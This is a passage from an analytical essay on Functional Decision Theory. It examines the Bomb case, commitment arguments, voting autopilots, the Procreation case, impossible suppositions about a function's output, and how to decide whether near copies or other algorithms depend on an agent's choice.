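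Let k be this chance, and suppose she cares only about what happens to the real person. Taking Left costs that person nothing if she is the simulation and B if she isn't, so its expected cost is (1 − k) × B. Taking Right costs $100 in both cases. With B at $10 billion, she should take Left only if she is more than 99.999999% sure that she is simulated. An agent who expects to take Left is that sure, but an agent who expects to take Right is far less sure. So Armstrong's argument gives an agent a reason to take Left only if she already expected to take it. The argument also isn't specific to FDT, since Carl could use it too, because a simulated choice *causes* the prediction.

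Bentham's Bulldog raises two objections. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone conscious knows she is real. Second, decision theorists usually assume that agents are self-interested, so a simulated agent would care about her simulated self and not about somebody else's $100. Dai develops a similar point. Someone selfish in this way can reason that if she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her to death, so she should take Right. An updateless agent can't have these values, because her utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai thinks this could be a real problem if the theory is meant for humans, who plausibly have such values, but not if it is meant for AIs, which we needn't build with them.

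Armstrong agrees that you should take Right if you know the predictor forecast Right without simulating anyone. But Fiona still takes Left if the forecast came from an accurate model of her decision function, since Yudkowsky and Soares don't require the predictor to run a simulation. So Armstrong's reply defends only some of what FDT recommends.

The LessWrong user dxu makes a stronger claim, which a reader quoted to Schwarz in May 2020. The person in one of these stories may be a hypothetical version of the agent, according to dxu, and her decision determines whether she is hypothetical. On this view, you are almost certainly real if you pay a blackmailer and very likely hypothetical if you refuse. Somebody who sees the bomb and takes Left would probably be hypothetical too.

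Schwarz replied, "I am sure that I am the real version of myself", and added that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see roughly what dxu meant, but he found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice. His reply seems right, because a merely possible person, unlike a conscious simulation, doesn't wonder whether she is real. Without the claim about who you are, dxu's point is just that an agent who would refuse rarely gets blackmailed, which describes Fiona's calculation but gives us no new reason to accept it.

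### Committing to Left

We could also treat FDT as advice about commitments, as in the earlier suggestion that people who do what they would have committed to do are cooperating with their past selves. An agent who thinks this way can agree with MacAskill that the bomb is real and that taking Left will kill her and gain her nothing, but still take Left because she would have committed to it.

On this reading, she keeps every known fact in her picture of the world but doesn't let the facts she learned after the commitment influence her choice. She still needs to know what she would have committed to, which depends on what she would have believed at the time. So which facts she sets aside depends on when she would have made the commitment.

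Before the predictor runs her simulation, Carl would pay almost $100 to commit to taking Left. After the simulation, he wouldn't commit even before opening his eyes, because the commitment couldn't remove a bomb and might kill him. Fiona would commit at either time. One commenter under MacAskill's post claims that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes, so someone who takes Right has failed to make a beneficial commitment. Dai replied that this person could say it is rational to take Right "given that no binding commitment was in fact made". Dai wasn't sure how to answer that without showing that something is wrong with being selfish in this way.

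Schwarz has some sympathy for the view that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves. But he thinks an agent who has bound herself no longer makes a decision when the time comes, and carries out the plan like an automaton. On his view, a rational agent might end up taking Left, but she couldn't rationally *decide* to take it. Reading Fiona's behaviour as a commitment makes it easier to understand, but it means giving up the claim that her choice is the best one given what she knows.

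### Who does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case mainly on results. They say that the arguments from precommitment and the value of information get their force from the fact that FDT agents obtain more utility. It is easier to see what this means using the $1,000 fine. Suppose 1,000 people would take Left on seeing the fine and another 1,000 would take Right, and the predictor is wrong about 1% of each group:

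| What they do if they see the fine | Average loss across the whole group | Average loss among those who see the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $10 | $1,000 |
| Take Right | $99 | $100 |

People who take Left do better than people who take Right if we count everyone the predictor made a forecast about, but worse if we start counting from the moment of choice. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a better test is how well a theory does in a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". He admits he can't prove this.

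MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares keep changing how they measure an agent's success. Sometimes they consider how much utility FDT agents get in general, sometimes the average if a problem is repeated, and sometimes how well an agent would do in worlds other than her own. Demski offers a more precise standard, by which the best agent is the one with the highest expected utility before she observes anything, according to the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill finds it striking that the paper doesn't mention this standard. By Demski's standard, taking Left is clearly better, but anyone who adopts it has already decided that the predictor's note shouldn't change the calculation. Bentham's Bulldog notes that a causal decision theorist can just as easily claim to get the most utility *causally*.

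Yudkowsky and Soares also ask us to imagine a beloved daughter. They think we would all be pleased to hear that she follows FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory were one we wanted to hide from her. MacAskill says it depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. A commenter objects that her decision theory makes no difference to whether she has the gene, which seems right. But MacAskill also says that if he knew what was in the boxes and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT. This is harder to answer, because if you had seen the bomb, you would surely want your daughter to take Right.

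MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate acts and dispositions separately, an approach he calls Global CDT. On this view, the hitchhiker should be the kind of person who pays, but paying is still irrational once she has arrived. He sees no contradiction, because the first judgment is about her disposition and the second is about her act. Similarly, a utilitarian can do more good by following rules such as "almost never lie" than by calculating the consequences of everything she says, even though the consequences still determine whether her acts are right or wrong. Bentham's Bulldog adds that unless FDT's defenders have an argument against this distinction, they can't infer that an act is rational from the fact that it is good to be disposed to do it.

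Demski argues that the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and that the best policy should consist of the best actions. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he sees it as a flaw in CDT and EDT that their followers would often want to switch theories in advance. MacAskill can reply that this gives them a reason to switch, but no reason to think that taking Left is rational. The utilitarian's rules don't settle the dispute either, because she needs them partly to make up for her limited ability to calculate, and nobody in Bomb has miscalculated.

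Global CDT doesn't even recommend the disposition to take Left if you acquire it after the predictor has run her simulation. By then the disposition can't affect what she put in the box, and it might kill you. Fiona asks what her function returns when its input is a bomb and a note, and the answer is the same whether the predictor is still working it out or has been dead for a thousand years.

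## Three autopilots and a father's choice: how far into the past the supposition reaches

When Fiona supposes that her decision function returned "Left", her supposition covers every occasion on which anything runs that function on the same input. Schwarz notes that we understand fairly well how to suppose a particular event at a particular time. If we ask what would have happened had somebody struck a match at noon, we can leave the morning as it was and change things from noon onwards. Fiona's supposition gives no such time at which to start making changes, and Schwarz says we have no good models for supposing something so general, even when it is possible.

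An agent who faces a problem only once can mostly ignore this. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona doesn't imagine her function returning one thing today and another tomorrow for the same input. If she makes the same decision many times and supposes a different output now, she must also suppose it for the earlier occasions, including the ones she remembers.

### Three autopilots and a majority vote

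In November 2022, D returned to the comments under Schwarz's post with a case about a plane. Three identical autopilots each work out how to move the control surfaces, many times a second, and a circuit carries out any command that at least two of them agree on. The design deliberately prevents one unit's command from having any effect by itself, so that a cosmic ray that flips a bit in one autopilot won't steer the plane.

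For a unit that follows CDT, turning left and turning right have the same expected utility. Its command can't influence those of the other two units, which will almost certainly match each other, so the plane will follow them either way. According to D, landing at the nearest airport would have higher expected utility, because there is a remote possibility that both of the other units have failed and that this one would be flying the plane alone, which is risky. Three CDT autopilots would therefore, on D's account, divert a plane that has nothing wrong with it.

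D seems to have overlooked a more likely failure. If a cosmic ray hits each unit independently with probability one in a million, it is about two million times more likely that exactly one of the other two has failed than that both have. In that case, this unit has to match the healthy one to form a majority, so it should do whatever it expects the healthy one to do, whether that is steering correctly or diverting. CDT doesn't determine which it should expect. Schwarz likewise thought that CDT's advice depended on details D hadn't given.

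An FDT unit doesn't have this difficulty. All three units run the same function, so when one supposes that the function returned "turn left", it supposes that all three commanded a left turn and the plane turned. D objects that the unit would also have to suppose that all three had commanded left turns in similar circumstances earlier in the flight, and the instruments show that they didn't. D thinks an autopilot will crash if it invents a past to fit each command and then has to reconcile that past with the present readings. Very few of the possible commands keep a plane in the air, so the unit can't rely on luck, as it might in a problem with two boxes. D says that, intuitively, each unit should pretend that its command also controls the other two, but shouldn't extend the pretence to the past.

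Schwarz at first saw no reason for a crash. Pilots who are certain that they all said "go" a moment ago can still ask what would be true if FDT advised diverting. Presumably, they would all have said "divert" earlier too. When D explained that the commands were fine adjustments to the controls, Schwarz understood the worry. If an act has to be finely tuned to the actual past and present, an agent who evaluates it in situations with a different past and present is likely to get it wrong. He wished for "a simple toy scenario where this hunch can be confirmed".

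He also suggested that we might do better to treat such units as parts of one larger agent and choose commands for the whole system. This seems sensible for autopilots, but it doesn't help with another version he describes, in which three human pilots vote on whether to continue. They work from the same data, but each is a separate agent. Under EDT, each pilot should vote to continue, while under CDT it seems each should vote to divert. Schwarz found this perplexing because it looks like a problem similar to Newcomb's that someone could actually set up.

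### A plane that tilts three ways

Neither Schwarz nor D built the toy scenario, so the one that follows is not theirs. A plane can be level (0) or tilt one notch to the left (−1) or to the right (+1). At each step, all three units read the tilt and issue a command of −1, 0 or +1. Then a gust of −1, 0 or +1 hits the plane:

```
next tilt  =  tilt  +  majority command  +  gust
```

The plane crashes if it tilts more than one notch either way. The right command is the opposite of the reading, because it cancels the tilt and leaves only the gust. Suppose for now that the three possible gusts are equally likely and that each gust is independent of the last. If the reading is +1, commanding −1 is safe, commanding 0 crashes the plane one time in three, and commanding +1 crashes it two times in three.

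If the observation input x contains everything the units have observed since take-off, it gets longer at every step, so no earlier step had the same input. Supposing a different output for the present history therefore changes all three present commands and none of the past ones. The chance of having reached this history is the same whichever output a unit supposes, as with Fiona's rain, so the unit compares the three crash risks above and commands −1. This is what D wanted, since each unit reasons as if it controlled the other two but not the past.

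If x contains only the current reading, every "+1" is the same input. Supposing that the function returns 0 for "+1" changes the commands at every step where the plane tilts to the right, past or future, so the unit has to evaluate whole flights from take-off. Suppose a flight has ten steps and starts level, and the units respond correctly to the other two readings. If their response to "+1" is −1, the plane always arrives. It crashes on about 70% of flights if their response is 0, and on about 97% if it is +1. The unit therefore commands −1 again. The supposed past differs from the real one but is consistent, because the different commands led to different tilts. Commanding the opposite of the reading is also at least as good as any other response, however the units respond to the other readings, so they can evaluate one response at a time without getting stuck.

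The crash D foresaw can happen if a unit rewrites its past commands but keeps its present reading. Suppose it has read +1 twice in a row. After the first reading all three units commanded −1, so there must have been a gust of +1, since 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The unit now considers returning 0 for "+1" and changes the earlier command to 0 as well. If it keeps both the gust and the second reading, its model implies that 1 + 0 + 1 = 1. It can remove the contradiction by changing the gust to 0, but then its supposition about its own function also changes the weather in its model.

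This does no harm while the gusts are independent, because the last one is no guide to the next. But suppose the wind is steady, so that the same gust comes every time. The unit's predictions are then:

```
command −1:   the last gust was +1,   so next tilt  =  1 − 1 + 1  =  1
command  0:   the last gust was  0,   so next tilt  =  1 + 0 + 0  =  1
command +1:   the last gust was −1,   so next tilt  =  1 + 1 − 1  =  1
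```

The unit rates all three commands as equally safe, so it has no basis for choosing the only one that keeps the plane in the air. The wind is actually still pushing the plane to the right, so commanding 0 would take the tilt to 2 and +1 would take it to 3. On a real plane, with thousands of possible commands, the unit would almost certainly pick a fatal one.

So the hunch is right about an agent who combines a rewritten past with her present observations. But equation (4) doesn't require her to hold an observation fixed after changing the commands that produced it. (The extra term in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for the transparent boxes would require this if we read it as conditioning.) They describe x as an "observation history", and if we take this literally, the past commands stay as they were and the plane flies normally.

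### How much history belongs in the input?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't always take it literally themselves. In one of their examples, getting fit takes a few dozen gym visits and would be worth $1,000,000 to Fiona, but she would gain $1,000 by skipping any one visit. Carl always skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient for going in the future. Fiona goes, because she sees no relevant difference between this week's decision and next week's and so assumes she will decide both the same way.

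If x were her full history, though, every week would have a different input, since she would remember at least one more week each time. Changing this week's output would then not change her output in any other week, and she would skip the gym, like Carl. To get the answer they want, Yudkowsky and Soares need either an x that leaves out some of what she remembers or arrows in her dependence graph between her outputs for different weeks, but they don't say which.

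Topper takes the first course, in which x contains only "problem-relevant data" and an agent should get the same output whenever and wherever the relevant circumstances are the same. This makes the gym example work, but x can also leave out too much. Suppose Fiona has become fit and would gain nothing from more visits. If her input is just "it is gym day", then skipping today means she always skipped and never got fit. She would have to keep going, at a cost of $1,000 a visit, unless her life contained more than 1,000 gym days. If her input also includes "I am already fit", she can stop.

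What counts as relevant also depends on how the world works. If gusts are independent, a unit needs only the current reading. In a steady wind, the previous reading and command show which way the wind is blowing, and a unit that used them could keep the plane level. So Fiona can't decide what to put in x until she has a model of the problem, although equation (4) treats the two as separate and already given.

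An input can also contain too much detail. The sensors on the three autopilots won't agree to the last decimal place. If x is the full history of exact readings, the three units have different inputs, and a unit that changes its output changes only its own command. The other two then outvote it, so, like a CDT unit, it has no reason to prefer one direction to another. Rounding the readings would usually help, since 0.98 and 1.01 both become 1, but 0.49 and 0.51 would still become different inputs.

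A better solution is to choose a whole policy before using any input, as in McAllister's procedure. Three units with the same background model then pick the same policy even if their readings differ, and each evaluates a change to the policy as a change to all three. The policy "Command the opposite of your reading, to the nearest notch" works well whatever the decimals are. This seems to be one of the problems with several agents in which Yudkowsky and Soares expect policies to matter. Choosing a policy first only works if the readings are in x and not already in P.

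### The father's choice

In the case Schwarz calls Procreation, the past decision is somebody else's, whereas the plane's earlier commands were its own. A man is wondering whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having a child, there is a significant probability that the man would never have been born. Schwarz concludes that under FDT the man should have the child.

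Schwarz gives no figures, so suppose that a good life without children is worth 100, a miserable life 20, and no life 0. Suppose also that there is a 0.9 probability that the man's existence depends on the same verdict.

```
FDT:   "have a child"   =   20
       "don't"          =   0.9 × 0  +  0.1 × 100   =   10

CDT:   "have a child"   =   20
       "don't"          =   100
```

FDT recommends having the child whenever this probability is above 0.8. CDT holds the man's existence fixed, since nothing he does now could cause him not to have been born.

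However, FDT gives this advice only if father and son have the same input. They share no memories, so if the input x is a full observation history, the son's output has no bearing on what his father did, and FDT agrees with CDT. Schwarz's conclusion requires a coarser input, such as "a man who is wondering whether to have a child". The gym example also needs a coarse input (or arrows that have the same effect). So anyone who argues that Fiona should go to the gym because her weeks are alike has to explain why the father's choice and the son's aren't alike in the same sense.

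James, who had also objected to Schwarz's blackmail case, argued in October 2022 that the son has a reason to have a child because his own existence is at stake, but his father's existence didn't depend on the choice. The father should therefore have declined to have a child. If he had one anyway, his decision must have differed from the son's in some way, so the two decisions aren't linked. An earlier commenter, artifax, had traced the problem back through the generations. The father would have needed the same reason as the son, and so would the grandfather, until we reach an ancestor who had no such reason and declined, so that none of his descendants would exist to face the problem.

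Schwarz replied to James that he had said only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, not that the father actually did. He said that CDT and EDT can both handle this without paradox, and that he would want to see FDT properly applied to the case before changing his mind.

We can apply it to a family with ten possible generations. The founder exists whatever anyone decides, and each later man exists only if the one before him had a child. No man knows his generation, so all ten have the same input. Nine of them exist only if the function returns "have a child", which gives us the 0.9. If it returns "have a child", all ten men live miserably, and the average is 20. If it returns "don't", the founder gets 100 and the other nine never exist, so the average across all ten is 10. FDT therefore recommends having a child, and even the founder has one, because he can't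 tell he is the founder.

Now suppose every man knows his generation. The founder's input is then unique to him, and he declines to have a child, since having one would only make him miserable. Any later man would decline too, because his existence would depend on what the function returned for his father's input, not for his own. James and artifax are right about this second family, but Schwarz's description fits the first one better.

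In 2019, Schwarz said he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better than CDT agents in Procreation. The first family provides one, but only if we count men who never exist. Across all ten possible men, following FDT's advice gives an average of 20, and declining gives 10. Among only the men who are born, following it gives 20 and declining gives 100. If we think someone who never exists has missed nothing, we will agree with Schwarz.

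Other defenders of FDT accept that it recommends having the child but think the comparison with CDT is unfair. In January 2022, a commenter pointed out that the CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, whereas the FDT agent chooses between a bad life and none. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* raises the same objection and proposes a revised case, Procreation*, in which the father followed the same theory as his child. FDT agents then live miserably and CDT agents don't exist, or mostly don't if we keep the 0.9.

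The same post also gives both agents a father who follows CDT, and claims that the FDT agent would live happily while the CDT agent would never have been born. This can't be right if the father faced the same choice, because he would have declined in both cases and neither agent would have been born.

In *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn says that Procreation punishes people for following FDT rather than for anything they decide. Heighn argues that once we stipulate that the father followed FDT, an FDT agent can't do better than to have the child. Heighn's opponent, omnizoid, replies that the agent could do better by following CDT and staying childless. Heighn answers that the choice is whether to have a child, not which theory to follow.

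Procreation* does seem the fairer case for comparing theories, for the same reason that we should compare Fred with a Carl whose Alice asks about CDT. But Schwarz's man isn't comparing theories. He is already alive, and his life will be worth 100 if he declines. Giving some other agent who follows CDT a different father doesn't give Schwarz's man a reason to settle for 20.

### Can a hypothesis about one's own function escape refutation?

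Schwarz adds that the man's decision gives him evidence about his father. He knows that his father had a child, so if FDT recommends having one, his father is more likely to have followed FDT. Suppose the man initially thought it 50% likely that his father followed FDT, and that men who don't follow FDT have a child half the time. If FDT recommends having a child, the probability rises to two thirds. If FDT recommends against it, the probability falls to zero, because a father who followed FDT would have declined. So a hypothesis connecting past events to an agent's own function can turn out to be false.

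This bears on D's worry of May 2020 that Fiona could never refute the hypothesis that her noisy camera feed is a series of outputs of her own function. She can refute it if the function returns definite bits. But D might have had a harder case in mind, like the transparent boxes, where what she sees depends on how she would respond to it. Suppose a predictor shows her a 1 only if she would say "one" on seeing it, and a 0 only if she would say "zero" on seeing it. Fiona always says what she sees, so either bit is consistent with the predictor's rule. No recording could contradict that rule, and the hypothesis doesn't have to contain the noise.

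Even so, Fiona won't come to believe this hypothesis just because nothing contradicts it. In Solomonoff induction, as D describes it, a hypothesis has to print the string she observes. A rule that allows either bit prints nothing until something chooses between them. If the hypothesis includes a list of the choices, it is as long as the noise. If it leaves them to chance, it gives the correct bit a probability of one half each time. Thirty bits of noise then reduce its weight by a factor of about a billion, just as they would if the hypothesis were that the feed is a series of coin tosses. It could overtake its rivals only if Fiona gave it full credit for whichever bit appeared, which would again mean treating a supposition as evidence.

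D's worry is closer to the truth for an agent who puts every observation into x. Her background model never changes, so no hypothesis becomes less probable in it, whether or not it is about her own function. As with the rain, this is usually harmless. But it can matter if one of those hypotheses includes a predictor who rewards or punishes her response to what she has seen. Like No-mega, such a predictor can influence her choice even after her observations have ruled him out, and how much depends on how likely she thought he was before she observed anything.

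## Two calculators and near copies: what else changes with the function's output

Even after Fiona has settled which facts belong in P and which in x, she can't use equation (4) without the dependence graph G, which shows what else changes when her function's output changes. In most of the cases so far, the story made the graph fairly clear. For example, an accurate predictor's forecast depends on her function, and the rain doesn't.

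Yudkowsky and Soares can't tell an agent how to draw the graph when the scenario doesn't specify it. Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but they know of no such method for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and aren't sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution. A footnote mentions another hope, that an agent might one day do without the graph and simply condition on a statement about her function's output. But they know of no definition of conditional probability that works when the statement is mathematically false. The usual definition divides by the statement's probability, so it is undefined when that probability is zero.

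Yudkowsky and Soares set aside how Fiona works out what depends on her function, because they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". She only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function returned something else, which doesn't require a general theory of the impossible. People already think about how their choices bear on other people's predictions. Setting the problem aside is reasonable as long as we can agree on the answers to such questions.

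### Supposing a false sum

In a December 2018 post, Schwarz says he thinks the problem starts before Fiona draws anything. He points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so box B would be both empty and full. MacAskill asks what the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 would be like. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value.

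If Fiona took this literally, she would judge whatever her function returns to be the best choice. If it returns "one box", her two-box hypothetical is an empty world, so taking one box looks better. Taking two boxes would look better if the function returned "two boxes", because the one-box hypothetical would then be the empty world.

Fiona avoids this by following arrows instead of deducing consequences, but Schwarz doubts that the results are still probabilities. When Fiona supposes that her function returned "two boxes", she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic. But arithmetic and the definition of her function together entail that it returns "one box". Anything that follows from a certainty should also be certain, so her beliefs in the hypothetical are incoherent. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's applies to FDT. The theorem derives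 expected utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference and belief, but Schwarz replies that it assumes that suppositions leave probabilities coherent.

Kocurek has an answer to the charge of incoherence. Suppose an agent imagines that a contradiction, "A and not A", is certainly true. Then A has probability 1 and so does "not A", although the two should add up to 1. Kocurek separates the agent's word "not", which she may be using in a deviant way, from the "not" that we use to state the rules of probability. Let A be a sentence that she both asserts and denies in her hypothetical:

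```
"A and not A", with the agent's own "not"      probability 1
"A and not A", with the classical "not"        probability 0
```

The rules only concern the second line, so Fiona can suppose something impossible and still have coherent probabilities. She may not need this, because a small model that contains a variable for her function's output, but not the axioms that determine it, is coherent anyway. In both cases, though, many distributions are coherent, and they differ on whether a near copy of Fiona changes its choice along with her.

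Kocurek's two kinds of "not" don't help with Schwarz's other complaint, mentioned before the autopilots, about supposing something so general.

### "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes"

Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. Fiona could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes in this problem. This involves no contradiction, just as supposing that she used a different algorithm involves none. Such an agent may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter.

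Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar substitute, which they call FDT′. An FDT′ agent asks how well she would do using each of a list of other decision functions, and copies the best one's choice. They think this gains nothing, because the predictor forecast the output of her *actual* function. If she imagines using a different one, she also has to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

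Whether they are right depends on how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor scanned Fiona's brain last week. If Fiona had been a different kind of agent, the scan would have come out differently, and so would the forecast. Nothing about this is impossible, and an ordinary causal diagram is enough to represent it:

```
GENES  →  FIONA'S DISPOSITION  →  SCAN  →  FORECAST  →  BOX B
```

If Fiona intervenes on her disposition, the scan and the box's contents change, but her genes don't. She takes one box without supposing that a false sum is true. Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", which Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention.

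Suppose the predictor has never met Fiona and has only studied FDT, as Alice did. The forecast would have been the same if Fiona had been different, so the objection to FDT′ succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine two causally unconnected calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently. The objection succeeds there too. Schwarz's supposition therefore gives Fiona a graph she could check, but it loses the cases where FDT goes furthest beyond cause and effect.

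### Two calculators

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land that puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when the ordinary one wouldn't. If we type 6288 + 1048 into both, the first displays 7336 and the second −7336.

If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the second calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. If a minus sign in that country marks a positive number, they run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how we choose to interpret its display. He concludes that even if a predictor simulates Fiona, whether she should take one box or two depends on how we interpret the simulation.

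But Fiona may not have to decide whether the predictor's machine runs her function in a foreign notation or runs the opposite function. Suppose the machine prints "two" whenever she would take one box and "one" whenever she would take both, and the predictor knows this and fills box B when it prints "two". On either reading, the million is there if she takes one box. An arrow can connect two different functions, just as the negative of a sum depends on the sum. A commenter on the 2026 Bentham's Bulldog post says that the calculators run one algorithm with different labels, and cites philosopher David Chalmers's work on when a physical system implements a computation.

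But once we allow relabelling, matches are too easy to find. MacAskill points out that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, because we can map its states onto an algorithm's states in many ways. If some part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm, Fiona would have to imagine a different economy whenever she considered a different choice. A match on a single decision doesn't even require a coincidence. A machine that always prints "one" agrees with Fiona about Newcomb's problem, and so does a machine that always prints "two" if we read "two" as "one".

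### An imperfect copy

Bentham's Bulldog asks about agents who are only similar to you, such as your brother, an earlier version of the same AI model, or an almost exact copy of you. A real predictor would probably have to rely on this kind of similarity. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a near copy of Fiona that agrees with her 99% of the time. If her function had returned "two boxes", would the copy's function have returned it too?

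Yudkowsky and Soares allow for imperfect models by adding a chance of error. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly will too, unless a cosmic ray strikes its circuits. But this chance of error applies to calculators computing the same function, and the near copy computes a different one, which it might do perfectly. It is more like a calculator working out 6289 + 1047. That calculator also displays 7336, but it isn't clear that its display would change if 6288 + 1048 were 7337.

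*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an undated essay on FDT's impossible suppositions, lists five ways to understand the claim that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. On one of them, addition makes a single exception for these two numbers. Then 6289 + 1047 is still 7336, although addition no longer obeys its usual laws. On another, the plus sign stands for a different operation, such as subtraction, and both sums change. Others change what the numeral 1048 refers to, or put everything to the right of the equals sign in base 16. Fiona has the same choice. If her function makes one exception, the near copy stays as it is, and if it follows a different rule, the copy may well follow that rule too. With p as the probability that box B is full, her two possible graphs give these totals:

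| | "One box" | "Two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow from her function to the copy | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| No arrow | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The copy agrees with her equally often in both rows.

Shared code isn't enough to give us the arrow. Suppose Fiona and the copy use the same routine to calculate expected utilities and differ only in how they break ties. The graph then has an arrow from the routine to each of their outputs. But when Fiona intervenes on her own output, she cuts the arrow from the routine to it, so the routine and the copy stay the same, and she takes both boxes. To change the copy as well, she would have to intervene on the routine, but equation (4) has her intervene on the output of her whole function. She therefore controls only herself, as does an autopilot whose sensors differ from the others' in the last decimal place.

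Perhaps she could be uncertain about the arrow. With these prizes, she should take one box if she thinks it more than about 0.1% likely that the arrow exists, so she could be nearly certain that the copy is independent of her and still leave the $1,000. Fred has less to gain. Suppose that Alice's payment either depends perfectly on his answer or would have been $20 anyway. If he gives back the $9, he ends up with $11 either way. If he keeps it, he ends up with $10 if the payment depends on his answer and $20 if it doesn't. He should therefore give it back only if he is more than 90% sure of the arrow. But Fiona and Fred can be uncertain about the arrow only if there is a fact about whether it exists, and Bentham's Bulldog denies that there is.

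### Why correlation isn't enough

One way to decide how the copy would behave is to ask what Fiona would expect it to do if she learned that her own function returned "two boxes". This gives a definite answer, but Bentham's Bulldog objects that it turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT, which makes the same mistake as EDT in the smoking lesion problem.

We can see this with Yudkowsky and Soares's figures. Smoking is worth $1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion have a 99% chance of cancer, and people without it have a 1% chance. Suppose also that the lesion is present in 90% of people whose functions return "smoke" and 10% of people whose functions return "refrain" (these two percentages are not theirs). If Fiona goes by what her function's output would be evidence for, her totals are:

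```
"smoke":     (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) × $1,000,000 + $1,000   =  $109,000
"refrain":   (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99) × $1,000,000            =  $892,000
```

She refuses to smoke, as Eve does.

One possible fix is for Fiona to revise her expectations only about other algorithms. A lesion isn't an algorithm, so she would smoke. Bentham's Bulldog then changes the story so that the lesion no longer harms anyone directly. Instead, an algorithm checks whether each person has the lesion, and if so damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Fiona now refuses to smoke, as she did before the fix, even though the correlations can be exactly the same.

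She needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are that ignores irrelevant resemblances, such as two agents making similar jokes, and does more than count how often their decisions coincide. Bentham's Bulldog can't see what such a measure could be based on. A footnote makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs are 100% correlated. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply that defends FDT's answers, leaves the question of logical counterfactuals to people who know more about the research.

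Refusing to count correlations also has a drawback. MacAskill points out that a predictor can be accurate without running anybody's algorithm. She might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or she might have painted box A green because that is your favourite colour. As with the predictor who looked only at eye colour, FDT would most naturally recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

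Bentham's Bulldog also describes a paradox. Suppose you are in a prisoner's dilemma, where you and another person each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if you both cooperate than if you both defect. The other person was psychologically identical to you until this moment, and has defected. If nothing you do affects their choice, you should defect. But then you have both done the same thing, so you seem to run the same algorithm and should cooperate. If you cooperate, though, you have done different things, so you seem to run different algorithms.

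Equation (4) doesn't produce this loop, because Fiona has to choose the graph before she considers either option, so she can't base it on whether the two choices match. If the graph contains an arrow to the other person, she changes their defection in her hypothetical, as she would change the contents of a transparent box. Otherwise, she leaves it unchanged.

There may be a better measure than Bentham's Bulldog expects, which is whether the two processes still agree when we change the problem. If we put $2,000,000 in box A, Fiona will take both boxes, and so will any near copy of her. If we offer her more money to smoke, the algorithm that checks for lesions will return the same result as before. This is still a correlation, but it holds across many problems, and it distinguishes the copy from the lesion even if both predict a single choice equally well.

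### Matching algorithms by testing them

A 2026 proposal called pragmatic FDT turns this kind of test into a decision procedure. It doesn't try to say when two algorithms are really the same. Instead, it looks for a relabelling r that pairs the inputs of one process with the inputs of another, and likewise their outputs, so that:

```
other process( r(x) )   =   r( agent's function(x) )
```

The two calculators pass this test if r leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of the outputs. The match doesn't have to cover every input. For example, if one calculator has a key that the other lacks, this won't matter to somebody who is adding.

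The agent then goes through four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much she expects to get from it.
2. She looks for processes that probably match her own function. She can compare their code, or give both of them many different inputs and try to find one where they come apart.
3. For each match, she finds the policy that would do best if the other process followed it too. She weights this by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT expects.
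4. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats CDT's recommendation. If none does, she follows CDT.

This does tell Fiona what to do about the near copy. Let q be the probability that the match is real, and b the probability that CDT assigns to box B being full. If a real match guarantees that the copy chooses as she does, she takes one box when:

```
q × (1 − b) × $1,000,000   >   $1,000
```

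If b is 0.01, she takes one box when q is above about 0.1%. But if she expects the predictor to have foreseen one box, so that b is 0.99, q has to be above 10%. She ignores a predictor who looks at her genes, because her genes don't change when she faces a different problem. She also ignores the US economy unless she can find a match she could profit from.

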